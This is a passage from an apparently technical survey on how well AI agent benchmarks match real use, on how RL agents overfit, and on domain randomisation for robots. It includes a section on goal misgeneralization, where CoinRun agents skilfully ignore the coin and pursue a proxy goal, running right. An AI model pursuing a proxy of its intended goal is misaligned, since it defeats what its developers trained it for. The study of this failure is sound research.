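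The researchers gave a language model, GPT-5, the text of each task and a flattened list of O*NET categories, and asked it for every category that applied, once for work domains, such as legal work, and once for skills, such as getting information. To save money, they mapped a sample of 10,288 tasks, adding tasks from each benchmark in batches of five until new batches added no new categories. The model produced a usable domain for 91.2% of tasks and a usable skill for 95.5%.

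The paper describes the manual check in two different ways. In the main text, two annotators checked 90 tasks, with about 90% agreement. In an appendix, three graduate students checked 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreed with the model on 92% of domains and 93% of skills. By either account, roughly one mapping in ten is doubtful. Some of the doubtful mappings bear directly on the main result. For example, "build a music recommendation system" could count as media or as computing.

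Still, errors of that size are much too small to explain the mismatch the researchers found. Most of the benchmark tasks fall in the "computer and mathematical" domain, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Only 1.4% of the mapped examples involve management and 0.3% involve legal work, although the researchers estimate that 88% of managers' tasks and 70% of legal tasks are digital. The benchmarks concentrate on two skills, "getting information" and "working with computers", and rarely test dealing with other people. Those two skills account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when weighted by how important each skill is to each job.

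Wang and colleagues suspect that convenience explains this, since researchers favour tasks they can state in a few sentences and check automatically. That sounds right, and it means the missing domains are probably also the hardest to add.

The benchmarks are also hard to weight. Three of them (WorkArena, WebShop and ColBench) contain 68% of the 72,342 tasks, so a count of every task would mostly describe those three. The researchers took about 300 tasks from most of the large benchmarks, which gives each a similar weight. But an obscure benchmark then counts as much as SWE-bench, which almost every developer of coding agents has used. A count weighted by how much developers rely on each benchmark might be even more lopsided.

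Whether employment is the right target depends on who will use the score. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of computing tasks and 40% of everything else. Weighted by employment, it scores 43%, which is useful to an economist but would mislead a software firm. Employment also includes physical work such as nursing and roofing, which a program on a computer cannot do, so Wang and colleagues report digital work separately. Weighting by pay gives another target, and makes benchmarks' neglect of management look worse.

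Occupations are also an imprecise way to count tasks. The 7.6% is the share of workers with computing jobs. An accountant fixing a spreadsheet macro is counted under finance, so the figure understates how much working time goes to programming. Employment figures also cover the work people do now, whether or not anyone would hand it to an agent, so they are a good target for claims about the labour market but a poor one for claims about the agents companies have already installed.

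### Benchmarks compared with logs of real use

For installed agents, the obvious records of use are the logs. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark in *REALCLAWBENCH* from the logs of OpenClaw, an agent that reads and edits files, runs commands and calls other tools for its user. All the sessions came from employees of one organisation using OpenClaw in their ordinary work. The researchers started with 76,155 sessions in which the agent had tools available and ended with 281 tasks, about one for every 271 sessions. Each task has a rewritten instruction, a reconstructed set of files and a program that checks the result.

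To see how well the tasks match real use, the researchers sorted both sessions and tasks into categories and measured the *Jensen-Shannon divergence* between the two sets of shares. Let t be a category's share of the target, b its share of the benchmark, and m the average of the two. Then

JSD = ½ Σ t · log₂(t/m) + ½ Σ b · log₂(b/m)

where a category with a share of zero adds nothing to its sum. The result is in bits and lies between 0 and 1.

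Suppose someone flips a fair coin to decide whether to draw a task from the target or the benchmark, then tells you only the task's category. The divergence is how much you learn, on average, about how the coin landed. It ranges from zero bits, when the category shares are identical, to one bit, when the two have no category in common and you always know how the coin landed. Between the software company's mix and its benchmark's, it is 0.22 bits.

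Lv and colleagues report this divergence along with total variation distance, the share of the benchmark one would have to replace to match the target. They used two sets of sessions as the target: the 76,155 they built the benchmark from, and 11,638 later ones that contributed no tasks to it.

| Benchmark | Divergence, original period | Divergence, later period | Total variation, original period |
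|---|---|---|---|
| RealClawBench | 0.146 | 0.120 | 0.271 |
| SWE-bench | 0.615 | 0.640 | 0.804 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.905 | 0.922 | 0.971 |
| WebArena | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of hard command-line tasks, and WebArena consists of tasks on websites. RealClawBench is by far the closest of the four, and it matches sessions from a later period slightly better than those it was built from, so its closeness is not just a result of comparing it with its own source. The later sessions come from the same deployment of the same product, so this comparison shows that the match lasts over time, but not whether it extends to other companies.

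WebArena's divergence of 1.000 partly reflects how Lv and colleagues drew the categories. They designed them for OpenClaw sessions, with labels such as code fixing and command execution, and no WebArena task fell into a category that any session used. With broader categories, such as "find some information" or "change a record", the two would overlap and the divergence would fall. Lv and colleagues say that a value of 1.000 does not mean the tasks are unrealistic. The measure also cannot go above 1, so a benchmark of closely related tasks can get the same value as one about something else entirely.

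Describing the same target differently can reverse which benchmark looks closer to it. The researchers also searched each benchmark's instructions for eight features, such as naming an existing folder or requiring the agent to run something. RealClawBench averaged 6.37 of the eight, Terminal-Bench 2.0 averaged 4.73 and SWE-bench averaged 3.85, so by this measure Terminal-Bench looked more like RealClawBench than SWE-bench did.

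### Why one benchmark has two distances

The same paper's abstract gives RealClawBench's maximum divergence from its source as 0.0448 bits, less than a third of the 0.146 in the table above. Both figures compare the final 281 tasks with the 76,155 sessions, but the smaller one comes from a separate check in which the researchers compared four features one at a time. The divergence was 0.0294 for task type, 0.0232 for the number of user turns, 0.0448 for the tools available and 0.0233 for the number of tool calls.

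The 0.0448 figure is for tools, so 0.146 should be compared with 0.0294, the figure for task type. The paper does not explain the difference between these two or state how many categories were used for the 0.146. The most likely explanation is that the 0.146 was calculated with finer categories. The check on task type used RealClawBench's five broad types, but the benchmark also has 31 subtypes. Merging categories never raises the divergence and usually lowers it. If the software company merged features and vague requests into "everything else", its divergence would fall from 0.22 bits to 0.19, and with a single category it would be zero.

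The sampling method would add to a difference at the finer level, because the researchers gave rare categories a minimum number of tasks so that they could study them. This moves the shares of the finer categories away from the source but may leave those of the broad categories almost unchanged. Chance contributes less to the difference. A random sample of 281 tasks over 31 categories would diverge from the source by about 0.02 bits.

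Both numbers make the differences look smaller than they are, because for similar distributions the divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference in shares. If a target has 60% of one type and 40% of another, and a benchmark has the reverse, a fifth of the benchmark would have to be replaced to match the target. Yet the divergence is only 0.029 bits, about the same as RealClawBench's figure for task type. Total variation distance is easier to judge because it equals the fraction that would have to be replaced, here 0.2.

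Checking features one at a time can also miss differences in how they combine. A benchmark could have the right shares of bug fixes and long sessions, but all of its long sessions could be bug fixes when the target's are not. The divergence for each feature would be zero, and an agent that is bad at long bug fixes would still get a misleading score.

### What filtering removes

The 76,155 sessions went through several rounds of filtering.

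| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Sessions with tools available | 76,155 |
| After removing automatic messages and templates | 40,713 |
| After removing short, unclear, duplicate or sensitive requests | 6,995 |
| After removing sessions that a program could not grade | 5,260 |
| Drafted as tasks | 414 |
| Released after manual review | 281 |

Nearly half of the original sessions were therefore not really user requests, although the comparison counts them as "real use". This barely affects the comparison by task type, since removing them changed the mix of types by only 0.0009 bits.

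The later stages matter more. To protect privacy, the researchers rejected sessions that they could not make safe without changing their meaning, and replaced private services with stand-ins where possible. Tasks that depend on passwords, private files, a graphical interface or an unstable outside service were more likely to be dropped or simplified, and an agent has more ways to fail on these tasks.

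The benchmark excludes anything that calls for taste or judgement, as well as failed or unclear sessions with no checkable end result, so that grading can be automatic. The filter therefore partly selects for work an agent has already finished. The grading programs can also miss poor design, insecure code and useful partial progress in the tasks that remain.

Rewriting also removes vagueness. A request such as "fix the thing from yesterday" can't go into a benchmark, so the researchers replaced such references with explicit ones. The same process would remove the vague requests that make up half of the software company's work, or turn them into clear ones. Rewriting also makes RealClawBench's high count of explicit features harder to interpret, because the researchers counted them in the rewritten instructions, not in what users typed.

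The divergences would not reflect any of this, because they compare how often each type of task occurs, and the filtering may change how hard the tasks of each type are. The best of the 14 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7, solved 65.8% of the tasks. If half of all real requests were unsuitable for automatic grading and the model succeeded on only 40% of those, its success rate in use would be about 53%. The 40% is invented, and to measure the real rate, someone with access to the logs would have to take a random sample of the rejected sessions and have people grade the agent's work on them.

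Test conditions need the same scrutiny as the tasks. RealClawBench stops every attempt after 600 seconds. Across all models, the average pass rate was 55.8% with that limit and 53.3% when only successes within 300 seconds counted. That difference is small, but the logs were also recorded with a particular harness and set of tools, and the paper warns that a different harness or different tools could change the scores.

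### Reweighting a score

Once the target distribution has been described, one can correct a benchmark score for a wrong mix of tasks without running new tests, by weighting the success rate on each kind of task by its share of the target. For the software company, this lowered the score from 78% to 51%. Lv and colleagues define such a score for RealClawBench, with weights taken from the logs.

How much the mix of tasks matters depends on the agent. Claude Opus 4.7's success rates on RealClawBench's five task types run from 58.7% to 70.1%, so its overall score would stay within that range however the types were weighted. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, succeeded on 56.1% of questions about data and code but only 25.1% of file-creation tasks. Someone planning to use Gemma therefore needs to know their own mix of tasks much more than someone planning to use Opus.

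The price of reweighting is precision. Suppose the company's benchmark has 100 tasks: 70 clear bugs, 20 features and 10 vague requests. To match the target, each bug gets a weight of 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, each feature 1.5 and each vague request 5. Ten tasks now decide half of the score. The *effective sample size* expresses this loss as the number of equally weighted tasks that would give about the same precision:

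n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w² = 100² / 300.7 ≈ 33

The sums run over the 100 tasks, and w is each task's weight. The company ran 100 tests, but its estimate is only about as precise as one from 33 equally weighted tests.

The formula assumes that results vary equally within each type. A calculation with the actual success rates gives a standard error of 3.6 points for the original score and 8.0 for the reweighted one. The company can therefore say only that its agent's success rate on the target mix is probably between 35% and 67%.

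More tests help only if they are of the right type. Adding 40 vague requests would reduce the standard error from 8.0 points to 4.7, while adding 400 bugs would leave it at 8.0. It is therefore better to describe the target before building the benchmark, when writing a vague request takes no more effort than writing a bug.

Reweighting also doesn't reduce the part of the gap that comes from differences within each task type. Dividing tasks into finer types can shrink that part, but leaves fewer tasks in each type. Several of RealClawBench's 31 subtypes have only two or three tasks, so one lucky success can change a subtype's success rate by 33 to 50 percentage points.

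Reweighting can't make up for a type of task that the benchmark lacks. If the company's benchmark had no vague requests, bugs and features would each contribute 18 points to the target score, for a total of 36. Vague requests, which are the other half of the work, could add anything from 0 to 50 points, so the true score could be anywhere from 36% to 86%. Software that rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1 would report 72%, which is correct only if the agent does as well on vague requests as on the rest. Anyone who tried to reweight existing agent benchmarks to match US employment would have the same problem, since all 43 benchmarks together cover only 56.5% of the work domains on Wang and colleagues' list.

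## How agents overfit the distribution they are trained on

Reweighting a benchmark score assumes that, for each type of task, the agent does about as well on the target's tasks as on the benchmark's. Whether it does depends largely on what it learned in training. An agent can get a high training score by memorising the environments it saw, following a cue that happens to lead to reward there, or adapting to the tasks' format. These habits stop working when the environments, cues or formats change.

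### Memorising particular levels

In 2018, reinforcement learning researchers still commonly tested agents in the same environments used for training, so an agent that had memorised a game looked the same as one that had learned to play it. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2018) introduced a video game called CoinRun to tell the two apart. The agent starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle ends the level, and only the coin gives a reward.

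A program generates each level from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same level. The researchers could therefore train an agent on a fixed set of seeds and test it on others without further learning. They used training sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and also trained agents that got a new level in every episode and played about 2 million in all. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, so one with only 100 levels could play each level thousands of times.

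| Training levels | Small network, training levels solved | Small network, test levels solved | Deeper network, training levels solved | Deeper network, test levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 30% | 99% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 39% | 98% | 66% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 51% | 98% | 87% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 70% | 98% | 94% |
| Unlimited | 91% | 77% | 98% | 96% |

Part of the difference between training and test scores comes from difficulty rather than memorisation. The test levels were all of high difficulty, while the training levels were a mixture, and even the small network trained on unlimited levels scored 14 points lower on the test than in training. A better comparison is therefore between each network's test score and the test score of the same network trained on unlimited levels. By that measure, training on only 100 levels lowered the small network's score by 47 points and the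 deeper network's by 65. With 16,000 levels, the differences fell to 7 points and 1 point.

The number of levels an agent needs to train on depends on how much can vary between them. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents trained on 16,000 randomly generated mazes solved only 67% of large new ones, while agents trained on 256,000 solved 97%. Much simpler tasks need very few levels. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, found that a simulated arm learned to throw a ball into a box at new positions after training on only five positions. When they added four more boxes and told the agent which one to hit, even 100 training set-ups were not enough.

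The deeper network reduced memorisation without any extra training levels. With 500 training levels, it solved 55% of the test levels, while the small network solved 37%. Cobbe and colleagues also tried several standard techniques on the deeper network, such as penalising large weights, switching off random parts of the network during training, and covering random patches of the screen with coloured rectangles. Each one helped, but combining three of them was only slightly better than using one, which suggests that they all address the same problem. Making the agent sometimes take random actions during training helped more than any of these.

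Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) had less success with randomness. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained agents in small mazes containing objects with positive or negative rewards, where a perfect score was 2.1. After training on 10 mazes, agents scored 2.1 on those mazes and about −0.1 on new ones. After training on 10,000 mazes, they scored 2.1 on both the training mazes and new ones.

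To see how much an agent could memorise, the researchers then gave every object in every training maze a 50% chance of having its reward reversed. The reversals stayed the same each time an agent returned to a maze, but an object's appearance no longer predicted its reward, so an agent could do well only by remembering each maze. Agents trained on 1,000 of these mazes still scored 2.0 in training, but about −0.1 on new mazes.

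They also tested two common safeguards: starting the agent in a random place, and "sticky actions", where the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose. These safeguards do work against a program called Brute, which had once beaten the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games. Brute searches for a good sequence of button presses and replays it without looking at the screen, so a single unexpected move ruins the sequence.

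A neural network can memorise a maze more robustly by learning what to do in each position, so if a sticky action pushes it one square off course, it carries on from there. Agents trained with both safeguards could still fit the mazes with random rewards almost perfectly, although random starts slightly improved their scores on new mazes. Adding the randomness only at test time didn't expose the memorisation either, because agents that failed in new mazes kept their high scores in the old ones.

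These results don't contradict the CoinRun experiments, because Cobbe and colleagues expected the benefit of randomness to vary a lot between environments. Randomness in training may reduce memorisation in some games, but testing an agent on its training levels with added noise is a poor substitute for testing it on new levels.

New tasks in a familiar environment now seem to be a smaller problem for language-model agents. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on only the easier tasks in a simulated online shop. Its score on the harder test tasks rose from 17.4 to 77.5. An agent that had merely memorised the easy purchases could not have improved that much.

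### Following a cue that works only in training

The CoinRun test can't distinguish an agent that has learned to go right from one that has learned to go to the coin, because the coin is at the far right in the test levels too. The deeper network could have reached its 96% on new levels by learning either.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on game levels where a coin always lay against the wall at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where it could be anywhere the agent could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that in a new environment the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

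The score alone can hide this by looking like partial success. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent included to show how often an agent picks up the coin in passing. *CoinRun* suggests that the trained agent may have got the coin more often because it was better at staying alive, since it did not seek out the coin and kept moving right past it.

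It is also hard to tell which cue an agent has learned. The CoinRun agents could have been heading for the end wall, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it kept going right and passed through. But the agents' critic, a separate component that estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Whether the coin was visible made no significant difference to those estimates. The component that chooses actions had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to associate reward with the wall instead of the coin.

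Langosco and colleagues propose a formal way to distinguish goal misgeneralization from ordinary incompetence. They compare how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing some reward, not necessarily the intended one, with how probable it would be if the agent were following an arbitrary rule. In a small grid world, an agent that walked to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of pursuing a reward, while one that got stuck when its starting point moved had a probability of about 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so the researchers judged the agents in the video games by their behaviour.

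The distinction matters because preventing memorisation can make goal misgeneralization possible. An agent that has memorised 100 levels will probably die early in a new one, wherever the coin is. An agent can run skilfully past the coin only after it has learned general skills, usually from many varied levels.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun training levels, the agents became much better at going to it. An agent that ignored the coin could have lost at most 2% of its training reward, and in practice less, because it would sometimes have hit the coin by accident. Similarly, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

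A little variation isn't always enough, though. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to guide a mouse to cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they widened the area around the corner in which the cheese could appear, the agent kept relying on the corner until the area was quite large. One possible reason is that cheese near the corner barely contradicts the rule "go to the corner", whereas a coin in the middle of a level clearly contradicts "go right". Training methods that deliberately vary the environment have to include variations in which the cue no longer predicts where the goal is.

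Changing how often objects appear can also cause this failure, even when the objects and rules stay the same. Langosco and colleagues built a maze with keys and chests, in which the agent needs a key to open a chest and gets a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In testing there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

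### Why a test from the same distribution misses the cue

Let R be the reward for reaching the coin and R′ an imagined reward for reaching the right-hand end. If D is a distribution of levels in which the coin is always at that end, then R = R′ whenever an agent finishes a level, and so

E_D[R] = E_D[R′]

for any agent. Two equally skilful agents, one of which goes to the coin and the other to the right, therefore have the same expected score on D. Fresh levels from D, however many, only estimate that shared score more precisely.

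Testers who include a few exceptions can still miss the problem if they look only at the average. Suppose they move the coin in 2% of the levels, and the agent never saw such levels in training. A test of 100 levels has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of including at least one moved coin. But ignoring moved coins would lower the agent's expected overall score by at most 2 points, which is less than the standard error of 3 points for 100 levels at a 90% success rate. To detect the problem, the testers would need to collect many levels with moved coins and score them separately. They would also have to suspect beforehand that the coin's position mattered.

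### Adapting to the environment's format

Language-model agents read a text description of the situation, write an action in a prescribed format and read the reply. The format varies between environments, and training on one format doesn't necessarily prepare an agent for the others.

Xi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters in one environment at a time, then tested each trained model in all five. In WebShop the agent buys products from a simulated shop, and in SearchQA it answers questions using a search engine. In TextCraft it crafts items from the game Minecraft, in AlfWorld it does household chores, and in BabyAI it moves around a grid. The table gives the results for the 7B model. The last two columns compare its scores in the four environments it did not train in with its scores there before training.

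| Trained in | Score there before | Score there after | Average change elsewhere | Worst change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 28.6 | 86.5 | +4.8 | −2.4 (AlfWorld) |
| SearchQA | 31.2 | 46.1 | +5.9 | −9.8 (AlfWorld) |
| TextCraft | 33.6 | 80.9 | +6.7 | +1.0 (SearchQA) |
| AlfWorld | 26.6 | 92.0 | +3.1 | −1.6 (SearchQA) |
| BabyAI | 67.0 | 88.8 | −3.2 | −18.3 (WebShop) |

On average, the 7B model gained about 41 points in the environment it trained in but only 3.44 in the others. The 3B model gained about 51 and 3.32 points, respectively. Some changes in the other environments were large, in both directions. Training in SearchQA raised the 7B model's score in WebShop by 18.5 points, because it had learned to search for key details, whereas the untrained model tended to paste the whole instruction into the search bar. The same training lowered its score in AlfWorld by almost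 10 points. Across both models, scores fell in 12 of the 40 combinations of training environment and unfamiliar test environment, mostly by less than 2 points.

The largest fall was in WebShop, where the 7B model's score dropped from 28.59 to 10.25 after training in BabyAI. BabyAI is the only one of the five environments that lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on the list and could not choose valid actions without it. Further training in BabyAI also lowered the WebShop score of an agent already trained in TextCraft, from 38.3 to 23.0.

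That explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. The 3B model received the same lists in BabyAI, yet its WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36. The five environments also differ in the knowledge they require, the tasks they set and the feedback they give, so this experiment can't show how much of the poor transfer comes from format.

### The same tasks with different tools

*Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of format by keeping the tasks fixed and changing the *tool schemas*, the lists of functions that define which actions a model can take and how it must write them. For example, a shop's software might have a separate function for changing an order, or one large function for everything with "change order" as an option, or it might require the agent to open a transaction, enter the details one at a time and then commit them.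 The researchers wrote software that translates each version into the same underlying actions, so any difference in success comes from the schema.

Eleven models attempted 2,748 tasks with up to 32 equivalent schemas, and success ranged from complete failure to 97%. Splitting functions into smaller ones did little harm, but merging each area's functions into one lowered success by a median of 19 points. Some models chose the right action but kept calling functions by their original names, which the new schema did not accept. The newest open models were the most robust, but the two closed models still varied by 32 points. Robustness may not improve steadily with capability. *It's Not the Capability* (2026) reports that sensitivity to the harness does not rise or fall consistently from weaker models to stronger ones.

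The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning on 2,000 requests. In one version, every request came with the original schema. In the other, the same requests rotated through seven schemas.

| Schema in the test | Before training | Trained on the original schema | Trained on seven schemas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | 82% | 81% |
| Functions merged into one | 36% | 47% | 79% |
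| Transactions | 28% | 30% | 62% |
| Agent must look up functions first | 7% | 13% | 75% |

Practice with the two schemas that require several calls per action helped a great deal on those schemas, while practice with the original schema hardly helped on them. In a separate experiment, the model learned by imitating example solutions, and its gains carried over to new combinations of the changes it had trained on but not to new kinds of change. On four existing benchmarks with rewritten tools, reinforcement learning on the seven schemas raised scores by an average of 3 points for schemas of the kinds in the training set and 0.3 points for the others.

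An agent can score low with an unfamiliar schema without having overfit, because transactions take more steps and give any agent more chances to make a mistake. Overfitting is more likely if training makes an agent worse with other schemas. When Qwen3-4B learned by imitating solutions written for the original schema, its success rate rose by 2 points with that schema, which could be chance, but fell by 26 points with a schema that grouped functions by class. Reinforcement learning on the original schema caused no such losses, so the training method matters as well as the training distribution.

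### Dependence on the harness

The tool schema is only one part of a harness, so changing the whole harness can have a larger effect. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Grok 4 scored 14 to 16 points higher on SWE-bench Verified with its developer's harness than with a public one. Some of that gain may be because the developer's harness is better for any model. Testing whether training has overfit a model to a harness requires comparing the model before and after training in more than one harness.

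*CoTrace* (2026) makes this kind of comparison with agents that learned to work in a command-line terminal. The researchers tested three versions of a model on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software problems, in both a minimal outside harness and the harness they had developed alongside each version.

| Version of the model | Outside harness | Own harness |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34.7% | 37.3% |
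| After imitating examples | 24.7% | 35.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 36.7% | 41.0% |

Imitation training made the model 10 points worse in the outside harness. Running it in its own harness recovered most of that loss, partly because it submitted code more often. The number of problems on which it submitted no code fell from 155 to 64 out of 300. But it solved only about 31 more problems after submitting code for 91 more, so failing to submit code was only part of its trouble in the outside harness. Even in its own harness, the model did slightly worse than the version before training, so the harness does not explain the whole loss. The move from terminal tasks to software repair may explain some of the rest.

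Training in several harnesses hasn't removed agents' dependence on the harness. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) found modest gains over imitation training in the harnesses used for training, but no significant gain in a harness held back for testing. A more elaborate method in *Harness-S* (2026) kept its advantage in two outside harnesses, Claude Code and OpenClaw, but success still depended on which harness the model used.

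*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. DeepSeek kept the model and tasks fixed, changed the harness, and concluded that the model's abilities transfer well across harnesses. Strong dependence on a harness is therefore not inevitable. But DeepSeek was assessing its own product, and good results in well-known harnesses don't guarantee good results in a customer's private one.

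### Which failures more data repairs

More data from the same distribution fixes memorisation, provided that the distribution is varied enough and the developer can obtain enough data. Each additional training level makes general skill more useful relative to memory. Agents needed thousands of levels in CoinRun and hundreds of thousands in the random mazes, but in both cases their performance on unseen levels approached what unlimited data could achieve.

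More data does not reliably stop an agent from relying on a cue that is always right in training. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, the agent can complete a million more levels by heading for the end rather than the coin. More data does help if the cue sometimes fails in training, because it includes more exceptions. If 2% of the coins are moved, 100 levels contain about two exceptions and 10,000 contain about 200. If there are no exceptions, the developer has to change the training distribution.

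More training data in the same format also doesn't remove an agent's dependence on that format. Suppose the software company's agent has learned from 1,000 bug reports that all name the faulty file and arrive through the vendor's harness. With another 50,000 reports of the same kind, it would have to learn to fix bugs it had never seen. But it could still fail when a customer writes only that the export page feels slow, because it never had to find the faulty file itself in training. It could also still call the vendor's functions after the company had replaced them with its own.

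## Training for a target that is only roughly known

A developer choosing a new training distribution often has only a rough idea of the target. The developer can estimate the target from records, train over a wide range of conditions, let an algorithm choose the conditions during training, or prepare for the worst of several plausible targets. These options are listed roughly in order of how much they assume about the target, from most to least.

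The tuned helicopter controller scores 95 in light wind and 20 in strong wind, while the cautious one scores 85 and 75. If strong wind blows a fraction p of the time, their average scores are 95 − 75p and 85 − 10p, so the tuned controller does better on average only when p is below about 15%.

### Matching the target from records

Let J(A, θ) be the expected score of agent A in environment θ, and let T̂ be the developer's estimate of the target distribution. Matching means looking for the agent that maximises

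E_{θ~T̂}[J(A, θ)]

If the estimate is right and training finds the best agent, no other approach can do better on the target. But if the engineers use weather records from a sheltered airfield and their own site is much windier, they will choose the tuned controller when the cautious one would have done better.

In robotics, matching usually means *system identification*, which is tuning a simulator until it behaves like the physical robot. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues gave a real hand and a simulated one the same commands, recorded how the joints moved, and adjusted the simulator to shrink the difference. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (2020) describes a method that fits a distribution of simulator settings, changing it step by step until the agent behaves similarly in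 the simulator and in reality.

Both methods need data from the real system, and neither can match an effect that the simulator leaves out. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, give wear and the play between gear teeth as examples. They also describe system identification as slow and error-prone.

### Randomising over a wide range

*Domain randomisation* means training an agent in many versions of a simulator in the hope that reality will resemble one of them. The objective has the same form as before, but a deliberately wide distribution R replaces the estimate of the target:

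E_{θ~R}[J(A, θ)]

The developer now has to know which conditions are possible, but not how often each one occurs. The usual procedure, which *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) outlines, goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers build a simulator and calibrate it to the real system as well as they can.
2. They list what might still differ, such as mass, friction or delays, and choose a range for each.
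3. At the start of every training episode, the simulator draws a new value from each range.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the agent to raise its average score over all these draws.
5. The engineers run the agent on the real system without further training.

Tobin and colleagues applied this to vision. They trained a neural network only on crude simulated images, with no attempt at realism, to locate an object on a table. Each image had a new arrangement of up to ten other objects, new lighting, a slightly different camera position, and random colours, gradients or checker patterns on the surfaces.

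On 480 real photographs, the network located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average. A robot using two of the trained networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had previously controlled a real robot with a deep network trained only on simulated colour images. Accuracy depended on variety in the training images. It dropped sharply with fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures, and a network trained on images without other objects was off by 7.2 cm when they were present, compared with 1.8 cm for the full method.

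The network's error on simulated images was only 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so it had still overfitted to the simulator. Tobin and colleagues tested it on held-out simulated images, but these came from the same simulator, so the test could not detect the overfitting.

Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI automated the choice of ranges to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. Their algorithm starts with every parameter fixed at its calibrated value. It regularly sets one parameter to the edge of its current range, draws the others from their ranges, and measures the agent's average performance. If performance is above an upper threshold, the algorithm widens that parameter's range a little, and if it is below a lower threshold, the algorithm narrows it. The agent therefore starts with one simulated hand and gradually trains on hands that differ more from it. Over several months of training, it accumulated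 about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

The widths of these ranges depend on what the agent can handle, not on the properties of the real hand. A range can therefore extend far beyond plausible values in one direction and fail to reach the real value in another.

Randomisation can leave out a property that matters on the real robot. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) trained a 100 kg humanoid robot to walk in simulations that varied friction, masses, motor properties and delays, but not the softness of the ground. The resulting controllers worked on the real robot on an uneven, slippery laboratory floor, but the robot fell with every one of them on a soft gym mat 6 cm thick.

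They had more success with a different kind of randomisation. At the start of each episode, they created a small neural network with random weights, whose output disturbed the forces at the robot's joints depending on how the robot was moving. These disturbances could imitate many effects that the simulator has no setting for. All the controllers trained this way crossed the mat, although none had walked on soft ground before. This is only one robot and one mat, but it suggests that adding variation the existing settings can't produce matters more than widening their ranges.

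Engineers often adjust the randomisation after seeing the real robot fail. *HuMBLE* (2026) reports that a humanoid's ankles were too stiff in a first hardware trial, so the researchers added rough terrain to the simulation and trained again. This is sensible, but it means the randomisation range was partly matched to the target.

### What a wide range costs

If engineers train for light and strong wind in equal proportion, the cautious controller beats the tuned one by 80 to 57.5. At a site where strong wind blows only 5% of the time, the cautious controller will score 84.5, while the tuned one would have scored 91.25. The engineers have given up almost 7 points at this site to guard against strong wind that rarely occurs.

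*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes the same drawback in robots, which may move conservatively even in normal conditions. It recommends measuring the important properties first and randomising only what remains uncertain. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) notes that a range can also be too narrow to cover reality.

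The range's position matters as well as its width. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) reports that a walking robot trained with payloads heavier than the real one held its body too high and tipped over. Training with payloads that were too light made it crouch, and training with too much friction made it slip.

An agent that can tell which conditions it is in avoids much of this loss. A controller that senses the wind and switches between the two strategies would score 95 in light wind and 75 in strong wind, so training for strong wind would not lower its score in light wind. Akkaya and colleagues gave their agent a memory so that it could work out from its first movements what kind of hand it was controlling. Training on a wide range of conditions lowers performance mainly when the agent can't detect in time which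 conditions it is in.

### Choosing environments adaptively

Random draws waste a lot of training on environments that the agent has already mastered or can't yet learn from. An adaptive *curriculum* chooses environments according to how the agent is doing, as the algorithm for the robot hand did. Many curricula look for high *regret*, which is how far the agent falls short of the best possible agent in the same environment:

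regret(A, θ) = max_{A′} J(A′, θ) − J(A, θ)

The curriculum shifts its distribution P towards environments with high estimated regret, while the agent learns to maximise E_{θ~P}[J(A, θ)]. An impossible environment has no regret, because even the best agent fails there, so the curriculum does not favour it.

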